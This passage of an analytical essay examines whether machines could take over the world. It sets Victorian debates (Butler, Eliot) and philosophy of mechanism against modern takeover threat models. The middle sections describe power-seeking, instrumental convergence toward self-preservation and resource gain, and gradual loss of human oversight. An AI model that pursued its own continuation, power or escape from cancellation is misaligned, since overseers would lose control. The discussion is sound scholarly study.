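# Whether a sufficiently capable automaton could take over the world, and the objection that machines are only vehicles

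## The argument and the objection

An AI takeover is an event or process in which machines gain decisive control over the world, against human choice or without it. People have argued about the possibility since at least the 1860s, when the novelist Samuel Butler made the case for it and then the case against it in a New Zealand newspaper; his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints both articles. One side reasons that humans are a kind of machine, so a different machine could one day hold the position that humans hold now. The other side answers that a machine is only a vehicle, like a train that carries passengers where they want to go. A faster train gets them there sooner, but no improvement to the engine gives the train a destination of its own.

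### The argument, step by step

1. Human beings are automata.
2. Human beings gained control of the planet through certain capacities, such as planning, making tools and coordinating in large groups.
3. Nothing in those capacities requires a human body or a human origin.
4. Therefore another automaton that had those capacities in sufficient degree could gain control of the planet, including from human beings.

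A text from Lancaster University defines "automaton" in its usual sense as a machine that contains its own principle of motion. Step 1 needs a wider sense, in which an automaton is any system whose behaviour follows from its make-up and what acts on it, with no further cause such as a soul. Mechanism is the thesis that human beings are automata in this wider sense. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) opens one of its arguments for human-level AI with almost the same claim, "The human brain is a machine", where a machine is a complex system whose parts and their interactions are governed by laws. Thermostats and trains are also automata in the wider sense, so mechanism alone does not establish which automata could take over the world. It removes one reason for thinking human beings irreplaceable, and the rest of the argument depends on the capacities in step 2.

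Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls a closely related argument the "second species" argument. Intelligence lets people run complex societies and use advanced technology. Machines will eventually do the relevant tasks better, and humanity might then be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an entry in a research group's catalogue of arguments about existential risk, lists some objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. Calculators are better at arithmetic than anyone but have no power over people. The most serious objection is that people may owe their position to culture, meaning their ability to communicate and store information, and rather little to the individual brain. That seems plausible, but it changes which ability step 2 should name more than it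 weakens the argument. A machine would then need to draw on a shared stock of knowledge, add to it and pass it on. It is hard to see why a program that people can copy in minutes would be worse placed to do this than a person who needs twenty years of schooling.

The usual support for step 3 is that different mechanisms can do the same work. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the computer Deep Blue, which found winning chess moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov. On this view, the important question is whether a machine can predict and steer the world. Chalmers similarly measures intelligence purely by behaviour. On his account, a system with good enough outputs will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

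If the words "in sufficient degree" in step 4 mean only "enough to take control", the conclusion is true by definition and uninformative. The human case gives them content by serving as an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to a case where it has happened. If mechanism is true, humans are automata that have already come to dominate a planet. But humans took over from animals that had no laws, no engineers and no idea of what was coming. A machine would have to take over from the people who built it, and some people have worried about this possibility since 1863.

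### The objection and its five versions

A tool is a thing that does what its user directs and pursues nothing when no one is using it. An agent is a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal, whoever set the goal. A derived purpose is one that a thing has only because a maker or user gave it, as a hammer is for driving nails only because people want nails driven. The vehicle objection holds that machines only carry out human purposes and so cannot take over, however advanced they become. It comes in five versions, which people often run together:

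- Machines are parts of human beings, like extra limbs, so there is no second party that could take control.
- Machines depend on human beings for their construction, power and repair, so they could not do without the people they displaced.
- Machines have no will, so they will not want control however able they become.
- People discard machines that fail to serve, so the machines that remain are the ones that serve.
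- People feared earlier machines too, and those machines remained tools.

Dominik Schlienger defends the limb version today. According to University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, he holds that the computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand. If he is right, step 4 refers to nothing, because "another automaton" never exists apart from its users. But a limb moves when its owner moves it, so this version holds only to the extent that machines do what people direct them to do.

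The psychologist Steven Pinker (2019), in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues for the other four. On dependence, he writes that an AI seeking power without human cooperation would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", since it would have to build its own processors, infrastructure and robots. People could change this dependence, so the claim is weaker when applied to all possible machines than to present ones.

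Pinker's point about will is more fundamental. Intelligence is the ability to find novel means to a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else. In humans, natural selection combined reasoning with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, but Pinker sees no law that would require the same combination in a machine. This weakens the existence proof, because humans, the automata that took over the planet, had the motive as well as the means. The main reply is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

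On how bad machines are discarded, Pinker notes that engineers test technology before they put it to use and keep adjusting it afterwards. Rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers counted accidents and changed designs in response. This method works best where failures are frequent, visible and small enough to survive.

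The simplest version of the objection appeals to earlier machines. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Imagining AI can replace humans arises not from wrong views about tech* wrote in November 2023 that AI is merely the latest technology in a line that includes the wheel, the printing press and the combustion engine. Pinker adds that 1984 and 2001 passed without the dystopias that novelists and film-makers had set in them. The inference is only as strong as the likeness between AI and its predecessors, and a wheel has none of the capacities in step 2. The historian Yuval Harari denies the likeness, calling AI an agent and the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself.

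Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, quotes Harari to disagree with him. She holds that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on and regulate its own conduct, and that current machines do none of this. She also argues that the picture of AI as a rival comes from a mechanistic view of life, which she rejects. Pinker embraces that view and calls AI an existence proof that knowledge, reason and purpose need no immaterial soul, but he still thinks takeover is a fantasy. The vehicle objection therefore does not depend on the existence of a soul, and proving the mechanistic view would not refute most of it.

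### Could and will

Much confusion comes from reading the "could" in step 4 as "will". Chalmers points out that a system may have a capacity and fail to use it, because of what he calls defeaters. These are motivational when the system lacks sufficient motivation, and situational when circumstances such as a disaster prevent it. He is discussing the capacity to create intelligent machines, but the distinction also applies to takeover. Someone who accepts all four steps can still believe that machines have no will, which would be a motivational defeater, and that people would discard a disloyal machine in time, which would be a situational one.

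Further premises are therefore needed to conclude that an automaton will, or even probably will, take over the world. Ngo provides them by arguing that, without a concerted effort at prevention, there is a significant chance that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will gain control of humanity's future as a result. The argument from automata includes no claims about autonomy or conflicting goals.

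PauseAI's *AI takeover*, a page by a campaign group, makes a shorter argument. It argues that not every superintelligent system need attempt a takeover, but it only has to happen once, so it will happen eventually. An attempt can fail, however, and the argument also assumes that the chance of an attempt does not shrink quickly. A steady 1% chance each year comes to about 63% over a century, but a chance that starts at 1% and halves every year, as it might if safeguards kept improving, never adds up to more than 2%.

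### Sudden seizure and gradual displacement

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith counts an AI system as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. Machines could also end up in control without such an attempt. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which a very powerful AI system causes abruptly, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms compound over time.

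*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the slow route. Consumers account for around 70% of spending in the United States economy, and payment for labour has made up around 60% of national income for over a century. Firms pay people because they need their work, people spend the money, and firms make what people want. If machines do the work better, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and production can drift away from what people want. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not, and the winners use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

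This scenario does not require a machine with a will. It also meets Pinker's condition that people would have to work to hand over control, because they do so gradually through their purchases. Discarding bad machines gives little protection, because firms keep the machines that help them compete, and those may not benefit people at large. An objector could still cite Margaryan, who draws on Thomas Fuchs to argue that the agency people lose passes to those who design and control the machines, which would make this a takeover by owners. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power might concentrate in a few people, but doubt that those people could keep it, since AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee.

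Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that these scenarios contain feedback that worsens the danger but none that checks it. People who see their position worsening organise, strike, vote and sometimes reverse a trend. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, since they expect economic pressure to weaken the political and cultural means of resistance. Jedlička makes it look unlikely that these scenarios would unfold smoothly, but he does not claim that resistance must succeed.

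### Where "vehicle" stops being the right word

A person driving an ordinary car decides to go to the station, picks the roads and turns the wheel. The car supplies the motion, so "vehicle" is an accurate word for it.

A self-driving taxi takes the passenger to the same station but picks the roads itself, so the passenger gives up a decision that passengers rarely care about. By the definitions above, the taxi is already an agent in a thin sense, because it chooses steps towards a goal that someone else set. It is also still a tool, provided it parks and waits when the passenger gets out, and hardly anyone would object to calling it a vehicle.

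Suppose the owner of a fleet instructs a system only to earn money. The system sends cars to the airport before the evening flights land, raises prices in the rain, stops serving an unprofitable suburb and perhaps switches from carrying passengers to delivering parcels. It keeps doing this while the owner sleeps. The purpose is still derived, since the owner supplied it, but the owner did not choose where the cars go and might dislike some of the destinations.

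Calling a machine a "vehicle" implies both that its purpose comes from someone else and that someone else decides where it goes. Both are true of an ordinary car. Only the first is true of the earning system, so here the word begins to mislead. A writer for the Hoover Institution maintains that with AI "We are still driving the story", because humans design its uses. The fleet owner could make the same claim, but it would be true only of the instruction, since the system chose the suburb.

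An owner who can cancel the instruction, and whom the system obeys, still holds decisive control, so this is not yet a takeover. The owner loses that control only if cancelling becomes impossible, or so difficult or harmful that nobody does it.

Current AI systems span the same range. Most are based on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Someone who asks a language model to translate a letter has named the destination. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a browser or a command line, which a user leaves to work through a task in many steps. An agent told to "book the cheapest flight to Oslo" resembles the taxi, while one told to "run this shop at a profit" resembles the earning system.

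### What each kind of evidence can test

Philosophical argument is relevant to step 1 and to whether a machine with only derived purposes can do more than its makers put into it. Theory can work out what "sufficient degree" would mean, how long machines would depend on people, and which goals a capable system would tend to pursue. Its results hold for systems that fit its assumptions, but someone still has to check whether real systems fit them.

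History is the natural test of step 2 and of the claim that earlier machines remained tools. Surveys show what people expected of those machines, which is evidence about fear and only indirectly about danger. Experiments on AI systems can test the limb version and, at least in the form that matters for control, the claim that machines have no will. Researchers give a system an instruction and see whether it does anything it was not instructed to do. They can show that a behaviour occurs under the conditions they set up, but they cannot test step 4 because they cannot run a takeover as a trial. Records of AI systems in real use bear most directly on whether people discard machines that fail to serve. Nobody staged the conditions in these records, but they include only failures that somebody noticed and chose to report.

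## The Victorian debate: machines as successors or as limbs

Samuel Butler was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *Origin of Species* and began applying it to machinery. In June 1863 he published "Darwin Among the Machines" in the Christchurch *Press* under the name Cellarius. Two years later he corrected a mistake in that article in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, a drunken late-night meditation), which he sent to the same paper, referring to himself as "a previous correspondent".

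Both articles went into his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator reaches a country whose people once destroyed 271 years' worth of inventions, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it. The treatise fills chapters 23 (*The Book of the Machines*), 24 and 25 (both called *The Machines*). The only serious reply comes at the end of chapter 25 and borrows heavily from "Lucubratio Ebria".

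### Machines improve faster than bodies

In 1863 Butler compared the simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship, and concluded that machines had changed far faster than any animal or plant. He attributed the change to people keeping the machines that serve them and dropping the rest, which does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Engineers were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would one day be to machines what intellect is to us.

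The treatise in *Erewhon* supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and contrasts this with the last thousand, in which machines made their great strides. Its writer fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are turning into something else. He does not expect people to keep up. Children might one day learn differential calculus from their nurses, as they now learn to speak, but he thinks it improbable.

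The comparison of speeds is fair, and it shows that what machines lack today is poor evidence of what they will always lack. But it doesn't address who benefits from the improvement. Centuries of breeding sheep for wool made them woollier without making them rivals to farmers. If machines survive because they are useful to humans, the obvious forecast is that they will become more useful to humans. Butler needed further arguments to show that better machines would end up in charge, and he presented most of them as answers to objections.

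### The engine and its driver

One objection is that a steam engine may have strength but has no will of its own. The treatise writer replies that nothing else has one either, because what a man does at any moment depends only on his constitution and the forces acting on him. Two identical cowards who met identical terrors a thousand years apart would run away in the same way. This view is mechanism as defined above, and it predates by two years T. H. Huxley's lecture on whether animals are automata.

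He then applies it to a train. The engine seems unable to help going once the steam is up, while the driver can stop whenever he pleases. But the driver chooses to stop only where other people have told him to, or when something blocks the line. He obeys his employers because they give him food and warmth, which the engine also needs, and the train stops if either goes without.

This argument works against anyone who thinks that human beings have a will free of causes and that machines are inferior because they lack one. It is much weaker against the more modest claim that machines have no goals. A driver who gets no wages looks for another job or goes on strike, while an engine that gets no coal goes cold. Butler's treatise writer attributes this difference to consciousness, since the man is aware of his wants and the engine is not, and he calls the difference temporary. But the difference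 that matters for the question of control is that the man acts on his wants.

Butler gives a better example in chapter 23, a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall towards the light from the window. The potato takes steps to get what it needs, and would take different ones in a different cellar, and we can see this without settling whether it is conscious. A machine that did the same to get fuel would have a goal in the sense that matters here.

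According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, the economist Alfred Marshall read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. The paper described an imaginary machine with many wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine joined them with a loose band, and each repetition tightened the band until one wheel would turn the other. The machine could learn by association in this way, and also from good and bad results. If such machines made others like themselves with small variations, the ones best at supplying themselves with fuel would tend to last longest.

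Marshall's machine acquires its goals through learning and selection, as the potato did through selection alone, so it does not need an engine driver to supply them. Few of Marshall's contemporaries knew of the argument because the paper was not published until 1994.

### The clover and the bee

Another objection in *Erewhon* is that machines cannot reproduce. The treatise writer grants that steam engines will never produce young as animals do, but replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, and no one concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

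An objector might still say that machines do not reproduce their own kind, since a machine can make a thimble but no thimble ever made a thimble. The treatise answers that a butterfly does not directly produce a butterfly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before becoming a butterfly. The treatise adds that we mislead ourselves by treating a complicated machine as a single thing. It is more like a city, and each part of a steam engine has its own special breeders, which make only that part.

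This reply fully refutes the objection that needing outside help rules out reproduction, since a single plant that reproduces with outside help is a counterexample. The remark about cities was also shrewd, because it describes how factories make machines. No single machine has to copy itself, though mathematicians later proved that one could.

A bee visits clover for nectar, knows nothing about the clover's future and cannot decide to stop, whereas an engineer can read a treatise and change his trade. Butler's writer answers that people believe it is in their interest to make machines breed "always better and better", so the engineer follows his wages as the bee follows the nectar. Whether this is right depends on whether people can act together against their individual interests, a question that runs through the rest of the treatise.

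### Scrapping the machines that fail to serve

Chapter 24 contains the vehicle objection in nearly its modern form. The objection is that machines will always work for our advantage and not their own. On this view, the steam engine is only "a more economical kind of horse". People let a machine die out as soon as it stops doing what they expect, so machines exist because they serve us and must always rank below us.

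Butler's treatise writer answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He argues that machinery as a whole loses nothing when people scrap one kind of machine, provided that they build a better kind in its place. Anyone who keeps inferior machines, or destroys machines without replacing them, falls behind his competitors, lives in discomfort and perhaps dies. A mill owner can throw out any loom he likes as long as he buys a better one, but he has hardly any power over whether to have machines at all.

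This is probably the strongest argument in the three chapters. It uses the objector's own premise, that people discard what fails to serve them, to explain why machinery advances. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the same mechanism when they describe firms that must cut human oversight or lose business to firms that do.

A mill owner without looms loses to competitors who have them and to customers who prefer cheap cloth. In 1872 all of these people were human. The owner is trapped, but his case shows people losing control to competition. Machines would have to gain something more before anyone could say that control had passed to them.

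The treatise writer also argues, more crudely, from dependence. He says that if every machine vanished at once, along with all clothing, all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics, the human race would be extinct in six weeks. No doubt it would, but the same reasoning would imply that knives and clothes ruled people for thousands of years before there were engines. In chapter 25 he calls machines nearly as necessary to civilisation as air is to animal life, but animals are not subject to the air because they need it. Dependence becomes subjection only when the thing depended on can set terms, and Butler's engines do that only metaphorically, as when he has them "turn churlish" if their owners neglect them.

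### A slow change with no battle

Butler never describes an uprising of machines. In the 1863 article, people become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people, and they live rather well, because machines need them for fuel, repairs and the building of new machines. The only call for war comes from Cellarius, who wants people to destroy every machine and adds that if this is impossible, "the mischief is already done".

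*Erewhon* describes the change in more detail. In chapter 25, the prediction that "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches" comes from people whom the treatise writer is attacking. They say that machines and humans will never clash badly enough to fight, that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price, and that slaves with good masters are tolerably happy. The treatise writer also expects people to see themselves "gradually superseded by our own creatures", but he finds his opponents' contentment dishonourable and wants three hundred years of improvements destroyed while that is still possible.

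He admits that the harm would be great. Suddenly taking away steam power would not return people to the life they had before it, because it has allowed the population to grow. It would be as if the population doubled overnight with no more food. The argument about the fleet owner in the previous section led to the same conclusion, that an owner loses decisive control when cancelling an instruction becomes so harmful that nobody does it.

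By that standard the Erewhonians had not lost control, because they did cancel. They spent several years quarrelling over whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen, then destroyed the machines and went through civil wars that nearly ruined the country. The novel's plot therefore counts a little against the treatise inside it, since people who understood what was happening could still act together, even if the result was appalling. But it is only a story, and Butler could have given it the opposite ending.

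### Machines as limbs

"Lucubratio Ebria" begins with a monkey that learned to carry a stick, which helped its descendants walk upright and later served them as a club and a lever. Chance shaped the limbs of every other animal, but humans add limbs to themselves by forethought, and most of these new limbs are not attached to the body. An umbrella is an organ for wet weather, and a man's memory "goes in his pocketbook". The Erewhonian who replies to the treatise calls machines "extra-corporeal limbs". When a man digs, the shaft of the spade is an extra bone and the blade is a new form of hand. A train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people may own at once.

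This answers the comparison of speeds well. If machines are parts of people, then people are the creatures that have been advancing so quickly, and there is no second race to overtake them. It also addresses the argument from dependence. Butler observes in the 1865 article that a race without tools would not be human at all, which is close to what the treatise writer says about the six weeks. The treatise writer treats this dependence as bondage, but the article treats machines as part of human anatomy, and on that view depending on them is no more servitude than depending on a liver.

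Butler concluded that if a machine is a limb of whoever can command it, the main varieties of the human species are the rich and the poor. A rich man can attach part of a P&O steamship to himself and go from New Zealand to England whenever he likes, while a poor man has only his legs. Butler proposed to measure people by the horsepower they could afford to set in motion, and called the Rothschilds "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". In *Erewhon*, only millionaires have the full set of limbs, and the train that serves as a foot for five hundred people is available only to those who can pay the fare.

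This is partly a joke about snobbery, but it exposes a limit in the limb theory. The theory rules out machines governing people, but not people with many limbs governing people with few. Under the theory, nothing would have been taken over even if a dozen families owned every machine.

Another difficulty is that Butler's own list includes a person. A really well-developed man, he says, will have "a large box upon wheels, two horses, and a coachman". The coachman has wants of his own and could take the carriage out without his employer's permission. If he counts as a limb, then a limb may not do what its owner wants. The train raises a similar problem, since its five hundred passengers can only choose among the stations and cannot steer. The limb reply is right about the spade, the umbrella, and nearly every machine that Butler could have seen. A machine that chose its own steps would be more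 like the coachman, and it would be an open question whom it obeyed.

The Erewhonian who defends machines as limbs worries only that they might make people so equal in power that the weak would survive as easily as the strong, and that the human body might dwindle until a person was nothing but "soul and mechanism". He never asks whether the mechanism might not need the soul, a question George Eliot took up seven years later.

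### Eliot's dialogue: when we cease, they cease

"Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), is a short quarrel between two friends. The narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and pushes the light ones aside. Helen Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, identifies it as a real device called the Automaton, which the bank used regularly from 1866. The narrator wonders aloud whether machines like this will replace us.

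His friend Trost, whose name is German for "consolation", tells him not to be silly. Trost argues that machines are slaves that need our care and obey our minds. He sees them as extensions of the human organism, limbs with enormous power and very fine fingertips. Every new machine needs new human skill to build it, feed it and read its results, so he concludes that machines will cease when we do.

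Trost conflates two versions of the objection, and the narrator attacks the one that says machines depend on people. Trost himself likes to say that machines will need less and less tending as they improve, so the narrator replies that they might come to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. This is a good reply. "When we cease, they cease" is true of the coin-weigher only because of how its makers built it, and Trost expects later makers to build differently. Trost could have answered that machines needing little care would still need some. Instead he predicts that people will remain the "nervous centre" of all machinery: someone will press a brass button, machines will clean the streets of London, and everyone's mind will be free for higher things. This explains why people would enjoy having the button, but not why the machines would still need anyone to press it.

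Machines' dependence on people would also be weaker protection than Trost supposes, even if it were permanent. Butler conceded in 1863 that machines would need people indefinitely unless they developed reproductive organs, and he still expected them to rule. A sheep farmer would be ruined without his sheep, but to run the farm they would have to understand what he needs from them and withhold it together. People are much better placed than sheep to do this, so dependence does give them some leverage, but only as long as they can organise to use it. The example of the mill owner shows how hard that can be.

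The narrator then challenges Trost to show why there should never be a machine that takes in material to repair itself and multiplies "by some process of fission or budding". Once there is one, he says, natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field", and in any case idleness will already have left most people pale and pulpy. Even if Trost can't prove that such a machine is impossible, that doesn't make it likely. The claim that natural selection "must" drive people out is weaker still, because it assumes that machines and people would compete for the same scarce things and that nobody would do anything about it in the thousand years available. As Small points out, the narrator makes emphatic claims about the results of processes that nobody could know about.

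Chapter 23 of *Erewhon* argues at length that machines may become conscious. Eliot's narrator improves on Butler here by making a case that does not depend on machine consciousness. He imagines a planet of beings as blind and deaf as rock that carry on work as intricate as human language, with no consciousness there "even to enjoy the silence". A proof that no machine could ever be conscious would refute a good part of Butler's chapter but not the narrator's case.

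### How seriously they meant it

In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, written while *Erewhon* was still anonymous, Samuel Butler called the idea that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd". He said he had developed it "for mere fun" and put it in the book to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by Joseph Butler. In the *Preface to Second Edition* he repeated that the chapters were an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", and hinted at Joseph Butler's book without naming it.

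Butler had a motive for denying that the argument had "a particle of serious meaning". Some reviewers thought he was laughing at Darwin, whom he admired, and the letter is an apology. But he had written the argument out in 1863 and enlarged it twice, for a London paper in 1865 and then for the novel, which suggests he took it more seriously than he said. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that scholars still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it.

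Butler probably preferred the limb theory. "Lucubratio Ebria" opens with a glass of hot whisky, but in a covering letter preserved in his *Note-Books* he told a friend that he had written hardly a sentence of it without deliberation, and "upon tea, not upon whiskey". In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901 he recalled that this view of machines had led him to his later theory of life and habit, which he believed "quite sound". Others took the idea seriously too. Small compares Eliot's chapter with the work of the German philosopher Ernst Kapp, who in 1877 based a philosophy of technology on the idea that tools are projections of human organs.

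Eliot's narrator disowns his argument in the last lines. When Trost angrily asks whose premises these are, the narrator replies that they seem to be flying about in the air and that "Nobody really holds them." He says they have as much to do with real belief as walking on one's head for a show has to do with walking fast to catch a train. Small reads the dialogue as a parody of both speakers and of the way people were starting to write about the future. Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*, but according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, it is perfectly possible that she reached the same ideas by herself, since Darwin and Herbert Spencer were among her friends.

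An argument can be sound even if its author was joking, so the more useful part of Butler's confession is the charge of misusing analogy. The charge fits only some of his steps. He uses the clover as a counterexample to a claim that something is impossible, and one counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. The charge does fit his comparison with the horse and the dog, where he uses a likeness to predict how things will turn out. People tamed horses because they wanted something carried, but the machines of the 1863 article live in the calm of "a spirit that knows no wants", so it is hard to see why they would want servants.

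## Philosophical argument: whether human beings are automata

Butler's comparison between an engine and its driver works only if the driver is a kind of engine too. The treatise in *Erewhon* mostly asserts this without arguing for it, but philosophers had debated it since the 1630s. They began with animals, because most people find it easier to believe that a dog is a machine than that a person is.

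### Descartes's two tests

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes described an animal's body as a machine made by God, comparable to craftsmen's moving figures but far better arranged than anything people could build. He thought nobody could tell a real ape from a machine with an ape's organs and outward form. He believed human beings were different, and proposed two tests that would expose any machine imitating one.

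Descartes's first test for telling people from machines is free use of language. A machine might utter words, even cry out that it is hurt when touched in a certain place, but it could never arrange words in enough ways to respond fittingly to whatever anyone said. The second test is reason that serves in every situation. A machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each thing it does, so it will fail at some task, while reason is "an universal instrument". Descartes pointed out that a clock measures time better than any person. He took this as a sign that the clock has no reason, because a thing that surpassed us through reason would surpass us at everything else.

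The second test rests on Descartes's estimate that it is "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for one machine to contain enough special arrangements for all the occurrences of life. He did not foresee a single machine that people could rearrange for any task by giving it a new program. The first test requires only the fitting answers that the least intelligent person can give, and a current language model gives a fitting answer to most of what people type. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the further argument that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than these models provide. Whether the models would pass the second test is still in dispute. If they did, Descartes's evidence for souls would be gone, though souls might still exist.

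The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued in *Man a Machine* (1747) that human beings are machines too. He observed that sleep, hunger and drugs change the mind along with the body, and concluded that thought arises from the way the body is organised. Descartes could have accepted these observations, since he held that the soul is closely joined to the body and not just present in it like a pilot in a ship. La Mettrie's examples show that the mind depends on the body, but not that a person is nothing more than a body.

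### Huxley's frogs

Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, had better evidence. When an experimenter cuts through a frog's spinal cord, the frog can no longer move its legs at will. But if he puts acetic acid on the skin below the cut, the leg on that side comes up and wipes it off. If he holds that leg, the frog eventually uses the other one. People with a severed spinal cord feel nothing below the injury, so Huxley inferred that the frog feels nothing there either. The frog apparently did not intend to wipe off the acid, even though the movement had an obvious purpose.

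A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain does much more. It swims when thrown into water, and if someone slowly turns the hand it is sitting on, it climbs carefully over the edge to the other side.

Huxley's human example was a French sergeant with a bullet wound to the skull, who every few weeks spent about a day in a strange state. He showed no sign of pain when given electric shocks or pricked with pins, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Once, in this state, he wrote to his general to recommend himself for a medal. His doctor kept pulling away the top sheet, and the sergeant carried on writing on the next, until the last sheet had only his signature on it. He then read through that page and put in corrections where the words would have been. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the man was unconscious.

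Huxley thought that animals feel, although Descartes had denied it. He reasoned that human consciousness must have developed from something simpler, and that animals have a less developed form of the part of the brain that consciousness depends on. He concluded that animals are conscious automata, and that we are too. In his view, changes in the brain cause both an action and the feeling of willing it, and the feeling has no more effect on the action than a steam whistle has on the locomotive. We still have free will in the only sense he found intelligible, since we can often do as we like, as a greyhound can when it is off its leash.

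The frogs are good evidence that a nervous system can produce purposeful behaviour by mechanism alone, but not that it always does. Huxley was guessing when he said that machinery able to do so much without consciousness "might well do all".

The frogs also bear on the vehicle objection. A frog without its front brain is close to being a tool. It acts only when the experimenter triggers it, and it will starve rather than feed itself. The American psychologist William James wrote that an experienced physiologist could make such a frog swim, stop or croak on command, but had no such power over a frog with its whole brain. If the small piece of tissue that makes this difference is itself machinery, then adding machinery can turn a tool into an agent. The kind of machinery must matter a good deal, because adding carriages to a train does not make it an agent.

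### James's loaded dice

James, in *Are We Automata?* (1879), objected to Huxley's comparison of consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no effect on the engine. He had once drafted a similar theory, but now complained that it made feeling "a simple passenger" that may stay on board but not touch the helm. In this picture the human body is the vehicle. If Huxley was right, human bodies have already taken over the planet without feeling ever steering them.

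James argued from evolution that consciousness probably has effects, because it developed slowly, as useful organs do, and something with no effects would be useless. A simple nervous system does a few things reliably. A large brain can respond to the slightest hint, but this makes it unstable, and left to itself it would act as randomly as thrown dice. James proposed that consciousness corrects for this by comparing the possible actions and favouring the one that suits the creature's interests.

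His best evidence was that burns, hunger and suffocation are unpleasant, while food and rest are pleasant. If feelings caused nothing, natural selection could not have matched them to what is good for us, and burns might just as well have been pleasant.

Huxley's theory has no easy answer to this. But James's argument only counts against the view that consciousness has no effects, and human beings could still be automata. If a pain is itself a process in the brain, it can make someone pull a hand out of the fire, as any other physical cause can, and natural selection can act on it. James thought feelings and nerve processes were too different to be the same thing, but nothing in his evolutionary argument supports that. He also conceded that an unstable brain might turn out to act appropriately on average without help from consciousness. Something like this happens in a language model, which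 typically picks each word by a weighted random draw. Training makes appropriate words more likely, whether or not the model is conscious.

James gave his own version of the claim that machines have no will. He said that matter has no ideals, and that a locomotive will take its train through an open drawbridge as readily as anywhere else. This is true of locomotives, but the frog with the severed spinal cord still got the acid off, though it presumably had no ideals below the cut either.

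### Three senses of the premise

"Human beings are automata" can mean at least three things:

- **Physical:** everything a person does has physical causes, and no soul or other non-physical thing adds to them.
- **Deterministic:** the state of a person and the surroundings at one moment fixes exactly what the person does next.
- **Computable:** a computer program with enough time and memory could work out what the person will do, or at least the odds.

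Being physical, being deterministic and being computable are different properties. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, a radioactive atom is physical but not deterministic, although anyone can compute the odds that it will decay in the next hour. A system could also be deterministic without being computable. Suppose someone has numbered all possible computer programs, and a lamp is lit in the nth second if and only if program n would eventually stop running. A fixed rule determines at every moment whether the lamp is on, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out the answer in every case. Nobody has found a system like this in nature, but the idea contains no contradiction.

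The takeover argument requires humans to be automata only in the physical sense. If the capacities that gave people control of the planet belong to a physical thing, then humans are an existence proof that physical things can have them. Chance events in the brain would not weaken this argument, since engineers can build chance into machines too. Butler's example of two identical cowards who always run away in the same way illustrates a stronger claim than his conclusion required.

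Whether human minds are computable matters more in practice, because the machines people now worry about are computer programs. But the argument only requires a program that plans, makes tools and coordinates well enough to take over the world, and such a program could exist even if no program could reproduce a human being.

Whichever of the three senses is used, the existence of a physical thing with these capacities does not show that people can build another.

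### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and later the physicist Roger Penrose used a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that the human mind is not computable. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which a computer could list theorems one by one. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed that any consistent system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove some arithmetical sentence, G. G amounts to the claim that the system does not prove G, so if the system is consistent, G is true.

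*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which disputes the argument, quotes its central claim, that there are formulae which the system cannot prove "but which we can see to be true". Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician can prove.
2. F is consistent.
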